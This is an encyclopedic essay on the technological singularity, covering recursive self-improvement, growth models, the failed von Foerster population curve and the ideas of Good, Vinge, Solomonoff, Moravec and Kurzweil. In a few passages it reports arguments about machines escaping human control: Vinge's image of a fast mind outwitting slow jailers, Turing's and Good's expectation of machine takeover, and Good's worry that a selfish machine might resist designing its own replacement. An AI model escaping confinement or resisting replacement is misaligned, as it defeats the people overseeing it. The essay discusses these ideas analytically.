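# The technological singularity: self-improving machines and the standing of human beings

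## What the singularity idea claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machine-driven progress becomes so fast, or carries machines so far beyond human ability, that people can no longer predict or steer the human future as they could before. Most versions rest on a feedback loop in which a machine that is better than human engineers at designing machines can design an even better designer, which can then do the same. Parts of this loop already exist, since AI companies use AI systems in the research that produces the next systems. The dispute is over whether the loop can speed up enough to bring about such a transition.

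The word "singularity" has never had one settled meaning. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature. One of them, the moment when technological change stops speeding up and begins to slow, is nearly the opposite of the usual idea. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sorted the meanings by strength. In the loose sense, ever-faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He took a moderate sense as the core one, in which each generation of machines builds a more intelligent generation and intelligence rises far above the human level, whether or not it goes to infinity.

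### Outcome, process, mechanism and system

Much of the confusion comes from writers using four terms almost interchangeably. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) puts three of them in a causal chain: recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process, and the singularity is the hypothesised end state. The fourth, superintelligence, is the kind of system the process would produce.

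These steps need not occur together. Self-improvement might stop after a few rounds without causing an intelligence explosion. Human researchers might build a superintelligence without a self-improvement loop. The loop might also start with people instead of machines. Chalmers notes that people with surgically or genetically enhanced brains might find further enhancements that nobody today could find.

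Recursive self-improvement occurs when an AI system improves itself or its successor in a way that also raises the ability to make further improvements. An automated search for better neural-network designs improves the networks but not the search procedure, and Zhang and colleagues class this as the weak form. In the strong form, the system also gets better at making improvements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as well as through a single program rewriting its own code. Definitions vary widely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found some that cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity and others that require full automation.

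In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good used "intelligence explosion" to name the process in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones. Chalmers, in a later reply to his commentators, treated the term as a synonym for "singularity". Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, a much stricter condition. Someone who says an intelligence explosion is likely and someone who says it is impossible may well be talking about different things.

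A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chalmers suggested a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, instead measures superintelligence against large organisations of people. That comparison seems more useful here because organisations design today's AI systems, and a machine that outperformed every individual engineer might still fall short of a laboratory with a thousand of them.

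### Yudkowsky's three versions

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were treating several distinct ideas about the singularity as one. He separated three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

The accelerating-change school, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim adds that the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

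The event-horizon school takes its name from the boundary around a black hole, beyond which no light escapes. It holds that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once technology produces something smarter, the future will differ in kind from anything familiar. Yudkowsky read the novelist Vernor Vinge as making the strong version of this claim, that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, just as no one could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level.

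Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the third school. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of this claim, the loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it reaches physical limits.

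The three core claims are that technology accelerates, that smarter-than-human minds would make the future very strange, and that such minds would be good at building smarter ones. These claims support one another, but their strong versions conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099. The forecast contradicts the event horizon, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress driven by machine minds would be faster than Moore's law predicts. The strong event horizon is also hard to reconcile with the strong explosion, since nobody can predict that an absolutely unpredictable future will contain a surge to superintelligence.

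Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, argued that all careful accounts, despite their differences, share three traits: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. These traits describe what singularity writers tend to discuss, but they fit the accelerating-change school less well because a smooth exponential has no discontinuity.

### Four kinds of growth

Whether a process grows, accelerates or "explodes" depends on how each year's gain compares with the level already reached. Four quantities can all start at 100 and reach 110 after a year, but grow differently after that. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, here 10. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, here 10%. In super-exponential growth, the percentage keeps rising without limit, for example from 10% in the first year to 20% in the second and 30% in the third. Singular growth goes to infinity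 at a finite date, as does a quantity that always equals 1,100 divided by the number of years left before year 11.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 360 | 183 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 6,704 | 1,100 |
| 11 | 210 | 285 | 14,079 | no finite value |

In an example of singular growth, a quantity doubles after five and a half years, again after another two and three-quarters, and again after about sixteen more months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into eleven years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built his 1985 argument on the same pattern, with faster machines designing faster machines in less and less time.

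Singular growth is only one kind of super-exponential growth, and the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that recent modelling has blurred the difference. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) stresses that growth rates rising from 10% to 20% to 30% are no sign of an approaching infinity. In the table, the super-exponential quantity is six times as large as the singular one at year 10, so an observer with only those figures would wrongly expect it to be the one that becomes infinite. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth is singular unless one already knows the form of the underlying law. He adds that singular growth faces a physical obstacle, because every pass through a self-improvement loop takes some time and singular growth requires that time to shrink towards zero.

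Whether progress is linear or exponential can also depend on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. So the claim that AI progress "is exponential" means little without a stated measure.

### What infinity means in a model

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no well-defined finite value. The rule behind the table's last column gives an answer for every moment before year 11, but at year 11 the calculation requires dividing by zero, so there is no answer. Genewein and colleagues note that people now use "the Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid take-off, including kinds of growth that have no such point.

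Ord is not sure that anybody working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Sandberg found few if any people who do. Both treat the infinity as a warning about the model. Its equations describe a process only while certain forces dominate it. Before the date when the model reaches infinity, some force that the equations leave out must take over, such as a shortage of energy, a physical limit on computation, or a step in the work that cannot be sped up. The apparently vertical climb then turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve.

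Several researchers fitted the size of the human population to a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and they regarded the fit as good. Sandberg recounts that the real population stopped following the curve from about 1970. The model had captured something true about earlier centuries but did not predict later population growth.

A growth model that predicts infinite intelligence can still be useful, and the singularity idea does not fail just because infinite intelligence is impossible. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists read as signs of where the theory stops applying. Similarly, a growth model could describe a thousandfold rise in machine ability quite well and break down only afterwards, and that rise would be what mattered to the people living through it.

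Sometimes the infinity comes only from the choice of measure. Ord's example is a machine's average time between errors. If the machine stops making errors on some kind of task, that average becomes infinite, while the share of those tasks it gets right reaches 100%. This is physically possible, and the machine may still be useless at everything else.

### Five claims in one

People who argue about "the singularity" usually defend or attack a bundle. It contains at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

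1. Machines reach human skill at designing machines.
2. Better machines then improve the designing.
3. Returns stay high enough for growth to speed up.
4. The result escapes human prediction or control.
5. Humans thereby lose standing.

The claim about design skill is narrower than the claim that machines will match people at everything. Chalmers allows that the loop could in principle start with a system well below the human level overall, if it was good at making better systems. Research could also be automatable before it is automated. Cunningham and colleagues call it automatable when AI can make advances at least equal to those of human researchers at an equal cost, but laboratories might still employ people for years after that because of regulation or slow adoption.

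An AI system might improve at mathematics or conversation without becoming more useful to the people building its successor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a loop of self-improvement exists only if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, so the growing share of laboratory work done by AI is not enough to show that such a loop exists.

An intelligence explosion depends on how much each gain in intelligence contributes to the next. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo people at design, and his critics' best objection is that the gains might shrink. Suppose, as Chalmers does, that a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would be more intelligent than the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%, even if machines did all the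 research.

Cunningham and colleagues require that AI systems be sufficient to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power, which is a stricter test than visible speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Fast progress alone is therefore weak evidence of a self-improvement loop. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that AI researchers remain divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

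AI could escape human prediction or control even without accelerating returns. Sandberg describes a "linear" singularity in which machine ability rises at a constant rate, crosses the fairly narrow human range, and surprises everyone who had stopped paying attention. Ord considers AI research that runs ten times faster without any change in the shape of the curve, and finds that a decade of progress every year would bring many of the same dangers. Conversely, growth could accelerate in a few abilities useful for AI research and leave most of the world unchanged.

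Being unable to predict a machine is also different from being unable to control it. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win, and can still switch it off. People lose control only if nobody is able or willing to stop the machine, and that depends on institutions as well as intelligence.

The claim about human standing differs from the other four, which concern what machines can do and what happens when they do it. "Standing" may mean moral status (whether a being's interests count for their own sake), economic value, political influence or a sense of purpose. Conclusions about moral status do not follow from facts about relative ability alone. They require a further premise, such as that a being's interests count in proportion to its intelligence. People do not usually infer that neighbours who are more intelligent than they are may treat them however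 they like.

Machines that do more of the work could plausibly reduce people's pay and influence, but inferring that they will requires further economic and political premises. Even then, the loss would imply that people are worth less only if their worth is already assumed to depend on their earnings or influence.

One can accept every technical step of Chalmers's argument, including the loss of control, and consistently deny that human beings would matter any less. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone, to set aside disputes about machine consciousness, so his argument does not depend on whether superintelligent machines feel anything. If they feel nothing, it is unclear that they have interests to weigh against human ones. He says that judging whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad requires separate thought about how intelligence relates to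 value.

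## From Butler to Vinge, 1863 to 1999

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had appeared less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to machinery. Machines had developed much faster than any animal or plant, he argued, and people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to treat humans well, because they would still need human care, but he called for every machine to be destroyed.

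In his letter, Butler makes the claim about human standing without any feedback loop, because people do all the improving, roughly as farmers improve livestock. The mathematician Alan Turing gave the machines a larger role. In a 1951 talk quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he said it was probable that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had begun to think. He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, but gave no further argument for why greater intelligence would lead to control. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had developed the ideas of his letter.

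The word "singularity" comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, or at least from his friend Stanislaw Ulam's memory of him. In 1958, the year after von Neumann's death, Ulam described a conversation they had about the constant acceleration of technological progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted the passage and noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technical progress in mind, not superhuman intellect. In Yudkowsky's terms, von Neumann's remark combines accelerating change with an event horizon but leaves out the intelligence explosion.

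### A population curve that ended in 2026

Two years after Ulam's tribute, three electrical engineering researchers at the University of Illinois published a growth law that contains a mathematical singularity. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the ordinary rule that a population of size *N* grows each year by *N* times *a*, where *a* is births minus deaths per head. Biologists usually let *a* fall as *N* rises, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food until their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can communicate and form coalitions until humanity as a whole resembles one player in a two-person game against nature, so more people would mean better living conditions and faster growth. If *a* rises in proportion to *N*, the yearly increase is proportional to *N* squared, and the population follows a hyperbola that reaches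 infinity on a definite date.

They fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population spanning about two thousand years, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, each doubling of the population uses up about half of the time remaining. The fit put infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. With a margin that wide the exact day means nothing, and *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) explains the choice of Friday 13 November as a joke: it was von Foerster's birthday.

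That day has passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* on the Slovene news site 24ur. The formula gives 205 billion for the start of 2026. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects the real population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

The formula's growth rate was wrong long before its population figure was. Under the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.5% in 1960, 3% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked in the early 1960s at a little over 2% and then fell. It stayed above the formula's rate until the mid-1970s, so the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Real growth was slower than the formula's after that, and the formula's population figure caught up in about 1993.

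This probably explains why accounts of the failure give different dates. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the evident divergence from the late 1970s, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of schedule in 1994. According to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster*, the historian Alan MacEachern notes that the formula beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. So for about thirty years after growth had stopped accelerating, anyone who looked only at population totals would have found the forecast doing well.

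The margin of error didn't allow for a change in the growth pattern either, since it measured only how closely the data fixed the date if population kept following a hyperbola. Even with the date at the far end of the margin, in 2032, the formula gives about 33 billion people today. Von Foerster and colleagues were reassured that they had to extrapolate only 4% in calendar time beyond their last observation, but over that span their predicted population went from about three billion to infinity. They also ran the curve backwards for fun, which put a population of one some 200 billion years ago. Astronomers at the time estimated that the universe was about 24 billion years old.

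The curve had described a temporary phase. Better medicine, hygiene and food production had sped up growth by keeping more children alive, and as Origo explains, families then chose to have fewer. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, attributes the error to treating temporary demographic changes as timeless laws. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a mechanism to roughly halve the birth rate, which they thought would be extraordinarily hard to set up. The global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

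Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that population growth had driven technological progress, and that its slowdown in the 1960s prevented the singularity that the equation predicted. He suggests that AI might restore the feedback loop, because money could buy AI researchers without waiting for people to be born and grow up.

### Good's argument, sentence by sentence

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, had already described a loop with machines in place of people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He thought that whether it led to utopia or to human extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so people should give them the aim of serving human beings.

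In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would cost only a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good foresaw that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

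The version that people usually quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the next step cannot fail for lack of design skill. But the definition is so demanding that it excludes a machine that is superb at some kinds of thinking and poor at others. It also compares the machine with individuals, not organisations.

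Good then reasons that designing machines is one of these intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Suppose M is the best machine people can build. M designs better than they do, so it should be able to build a machine that they could not, which would have to be better than M. The reasoning works if the designers' skill limited M. It is weaker if something else did, such as the available components or the long education that Good's baby machine needed, because a cleverer designer would still face those limits.

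An intelligence explosion also requires a long series of machines, each designing a better one, and Ord points out that Good leaves this repetition implicit. The gains must not shrink too much from one generation to the next, as Chalmers shows with an example of diminishing improvements.

Good nevertheless wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He had made a milder claim in a 1962 essay, where a note defines "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed. He also allowed in that essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted humans, although he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. His certainty therefore applied only to what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Even that claim is too strong, because if the ceiling were somewhat above the human level, people could build the machine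 and the explosion would still stop early.

The next sentence calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Only the benefit depends on this condition, since a disobedient machine could also set off an explosion. The safeguard is odd because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be cooperative before they knew how to make it so. Quotations often omit the condition. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the sentence just before it.

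Good opened the paper with a strong claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Given that condition, human survival would depend on a machine that people did not yet know how to control. His 1962 essay suggests some of what he hoped for. Medicine would make giant strides every month, machines would offer useful political and economic advice, and an American and a Soviet machine might even decide to merge, which he thought a possible route to world government. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good had come to suspect that "extinction" should replace "survival", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

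In his 1962 essay, Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would appear in 1978. In the 1965 paper he thought someone would more likely than not build it within the twentieth century. Both forecasts failed, which suggests that he badly underestimated the difficulty of building the machine but doesn't settle what would happen afterwards. He was more accurate about the method, since he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and neural networks underlie today's leading AI systems.

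### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, first used the idea in print in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, as he records in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and thought it made realistic fiction about an interstellar future impossible. He gave the full argument ten years later, in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

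Vinge's 1993 essay describes four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human intellect directly. The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on its steady progress. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

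Vinge thought it very likely that intelligence amplification, his name for joining people with computers, would be much easier than AI alone, because the hardest problems had already been solved in humans. It would also let people take part in the change. He regretted that he could not show it was safer. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition that a newly designed mind might lack.

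Vinge thought prediction would fail because superhuman minds would differ from ours in both speed and kind. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, but people can imagine the consequences beforehand and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such simulations faster still and create even more intelligent successors in even less time. Vinge called a humanlike mind that merely runs fast "weakly" superhuman, and kept "strong superhumanity" for something more profound. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

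Speed alone does not make the future unknowable. A society of very fast human minds would surprise outsiders with its pace, but its members would still want things and reason in recognisable ways. Vinge's stronger conclusion, that the old models must be thrown away, depends on strong superhumanity. His case for that rests on comparisons with animals, and he wrote of what would follow the event, "I have only analogies to point to."

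Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent or contain the change. Every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, he argued, so a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first. To show why confining the machine would fail, he asked readers to imagine themselves imprisoned by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Given years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way out.

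Vinge died in 2024, and his window has about four years left. He wrote that if the singularity was not coming, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work that further progress required. Computing power has kept growing long past that date. There is also more direct evidence of machines doing research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day after a sign error came to light. By mid-August the company had also counted 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time for each human workday in its research organisation.

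Li and colleagues do not take any of this as proof of a self-sustaining loop. Vinge also expected an unmistakable event, in which progress would outpace people within months or even days. Nothing like that has happened, but his forecast runs to 2030, so it has not yet failed, and rapid progress in particular fields cannot settle it before then.

### Would posthumans be unknowable?

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's claims that September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. Vinge and Yudkowsky also took part. One question was whether humans could understand anything about posthumans, the beings who would live after a singularity. According to a popular analogy, posthumans would be to people as people are to insects, so trying to understand them would be hopeless.

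The programmer Hal Finney accepted the analogy but drew a different conclusion from it. Insects know nothing of human thought, but they can predict the few things about people that matter to them. A butterfly that flies away from large animals also escapes a human with a net, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. People might likewise predict some simple facts about posthumans without understanding their minds. Finney suggested that the economist Robin Hanson was already trying something similar by reasoning from general principles of selection and evolution.

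Finney's point disproves the claim that nothing would be predictable, but it is less clear how much comfort it offers. The butterfly's instinct works because butterflies have met large animals for countless generations, and those without the instinct tended to die. People have no such history with superintelligences. The instinct also doesn't protect butterflies from new threats such as insecticide, and people would most need to foresee the new things a more intelligent being might do.

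Vinge defended a milder position than his 1993 essay had suggested. He reduced it to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years if technical progress continued, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He added that he enjoyed speculating about the posthuman world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson had hoped to test a definite theory. He gave up in some exasperation, concluding that Vinge meant little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That seems a fair complaint about the theory, but Vinge's milder version is easier to believe than an absolute barrier to prediction.

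Damien Sullivan argued that the singularity had already happened, because language, money and law let people form organisations that can do what no individual mind can grasp. Companies build Boeing 747s, for example, though no single person fully understands one. Another participant, Mike Lorrey, compared the singularity to a horizon, which moves away as people become more capable and approach it. Vinge agreed that it might look that way to someone whose own mind was growing, but he doubted that they would still be the same person, just as nobody thinks of a child as merely a more capable embryo.

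Vinge also thought the most likely outcome was a very abrupt singularity arising from many small connected computing devices. The next most likely, in his view, was no singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Mitchell Porter ended the selection of posts by saying that he had settled the open questions by tossing a coin.

### Machines that speed up their own design

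The 1998 participants also disagreed about speed. Hanson quoted what he considered the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth, from Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and computers as capable as those researchers then take over the work. Their first doubling also takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed would reach infinity after four years. About a day and a half before that point, the machines would have completed ten doublings and be 1,024 times as fast as at the start.

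Yudkowsky replied that he had meant this as an illustration of feedback, not a technical argument, since nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. Thirteen years earlier, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) had worked out a fuller model, in which money buys the artificial researchers. The model tracks c, the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, which for c represents the original human community. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers.

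dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, the community grows each year by as much as that year's spending will buy. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the pace he saw at the time. Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once c is large, the c² term dominates, as it does in von Foerster's population law, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending.

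If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff found that the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Solving the equations exactly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. The exact solution for the middle case is as follows.

| Size of community | Years from start | Years for this doubling |
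|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| 32 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Infinite | 11.0 | – |

To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of ordinary progress would cut the price to 100 million, and spending ten million a year from then on would lead to infinity about eleven years later, around 2036. He did not take the infinity literally, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He wrote that the result would be like receiving relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, nuclear power, lasers and computers in a single year.

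Even the hundredfold figure depends on the model holding until almost the last moment, because in the exact solution c passes 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite. When c reaches 100, a dollar would have to buy about 8,700 times as much computing as at the start, compared with less than seven times as much at the old pace. Solomonoff admitted that for technologies not yet discovered he had only faith based on past performance.

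In 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec reduced the argument to two quantities, knowledge and computing speed. Each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. While people do the research, knowledge grows at a steady rate and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed. Speed then increases at a rate proportional to its own square and reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec clarified where the infinity comes from. The model can produce it without including spending or prices, as long as faster computers add to knowledge proportionally faster and each addition remains as useful as the last. Ord places both men in a little-known early literature that modern economic models of the loop partly repeat.

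Hanson's objections to Yudkowsky also bear on these models. If hardware improved in proportion to the number of people working on it, the doubling time should have shrunk as the field grew, and Hanson did not think it had. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time, or that a crowd of computer researchers in 1700 would have achieved much.

Solomonoff's equations can accommodate part of this criticism. If researchers get in one another's way, so that the rate of improvement grows only with the square root of their number, the middle case reaches infinity after about 18 years instead of 11. If instead each doubling of computing power per dollar makes the next one require twice as many researchers, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. Under this second assumption, doubling times would be expected to stay steady even as the workforce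 grew, which is the pattern Hanson thought he saw.

The equations also leave out manufacturing time. In the middle case, the seventh doubling allows about a month to design, manufacture and start using the new hardware, and the eighth allows about two weeks.

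## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its tests, 1999 to 2024

Solomonoff and Moravec predicted runaway growth once machines took over the research. Ray Kurzweil argued that progress had already been speeding up for billions of years, and that people could forecast the singularity by extending the trend. He named the trend the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and explained it step by step in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

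### How the law works

Kurzweil's law describes a feedback loop in which an evolutionary process uses the most capable methods from one stage to create the next, so later stages arrive sooner. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. By his account, the first cells took billions of years to evolve and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, while the World Wide Web transformed communication in less than a decade. A second feedback loop comes from investment, which grows as a technology becomes more cost-effective.

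Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then hardly at all as it nears its limit. Kurzweil claims that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, so the combined curve keeps rising. If each technology improves a thousandfold before it stalls, and its successor starts from there, three in a row give a billionfold improvement. But the total grows exponentially only if successors keep arriving on time and each has as much room for improvement as the last. The shape of an S-curve guarantees neither, so the case for the law rests on the historical record.

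Kurzweil's best data are for computing. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

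Kurzweil also made the broader claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every decade. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He seems to have given each decade the rate reached at its end, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. Either number is hard to interpret, because progress in general has no unit comparable to calculations per second.

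### A singularity without infinity

In the mathematical model in Kurzweil's essay, computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so growth is exponential. Moravec's model reaches infinity because each gain in knowledge multiplies computing speed. Kurzweil acknowledged that innovations generally do multiply one another's effects, and called his own assumption conservative. He then added exponentially growing spending on computers, which makes the percentage growth rate itself rise exponentially. The resulting double-exponential growth stays finite at every date.

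Kurzweil preferred this result for physical reasons. Ord cites a 2003 piece in which Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), Kurzweil derives hyperbolic growth as a possibility in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), then dismisses it on the same grounds. In the main text, he wrote that growth rates would "still be finite but so extreme" that they would seem to rupture human history. He put the universe's capacity for intelligence at about 10^90 calculations per second and added in the epilogue that even higher theoretical limits were finite. When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised the book, Kurzweil explained in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that he meant "singularity" as a comparison with a black hole's event horizon, not with infinity.

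*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's two most important forecasts: AI will do everything a human being can do by 2029, and people will multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045 by merging with it. The 2045 date, which he calls the Singularity, therefore marks a change in people as well as machines. Merging is also his answer to the fear that machines will leave people behind. Unlike Vinge in 1993, he thinks people today can say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

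### Is progress in general speeding up?

In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess takes the acceleration literally and supposes that progress doubles in 14 years, then in another seven, then in three and a half, and so on. After fifteen doublings and roughly 27 years, the next batch of progress takes about eight hours, which Bess considers absurd. His sequence is singular growth, like Solomonoff's, and reaches infinity after 28 years. This is a good objection to the view that every doubling takes half as long as the last, but it does not refute the rule in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, under which the rate of progress takes about a decade to double and that period shortens only gradually.

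The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis questioned the evidence. Kurzweil had used milestones that Modis compiled, from the origin of life to modern inventions, and the gaps between them shrank towards the present. But choosing milestones is subjective, and people find recent events easier to remember and to divide into separate steps. A historian a million years from now might count printing, the telephone and the World Wide Web as one milestone, which would remove much of the apparent acceleration. Kurzweil answered the charge of selective choice by combining fifteen lists from different sources, which showed the same pattern. This makes it unlikely that one person's taste produced the trend, but the people who compiled the lists all lived near the present end of it and may share a bias towards recent events.

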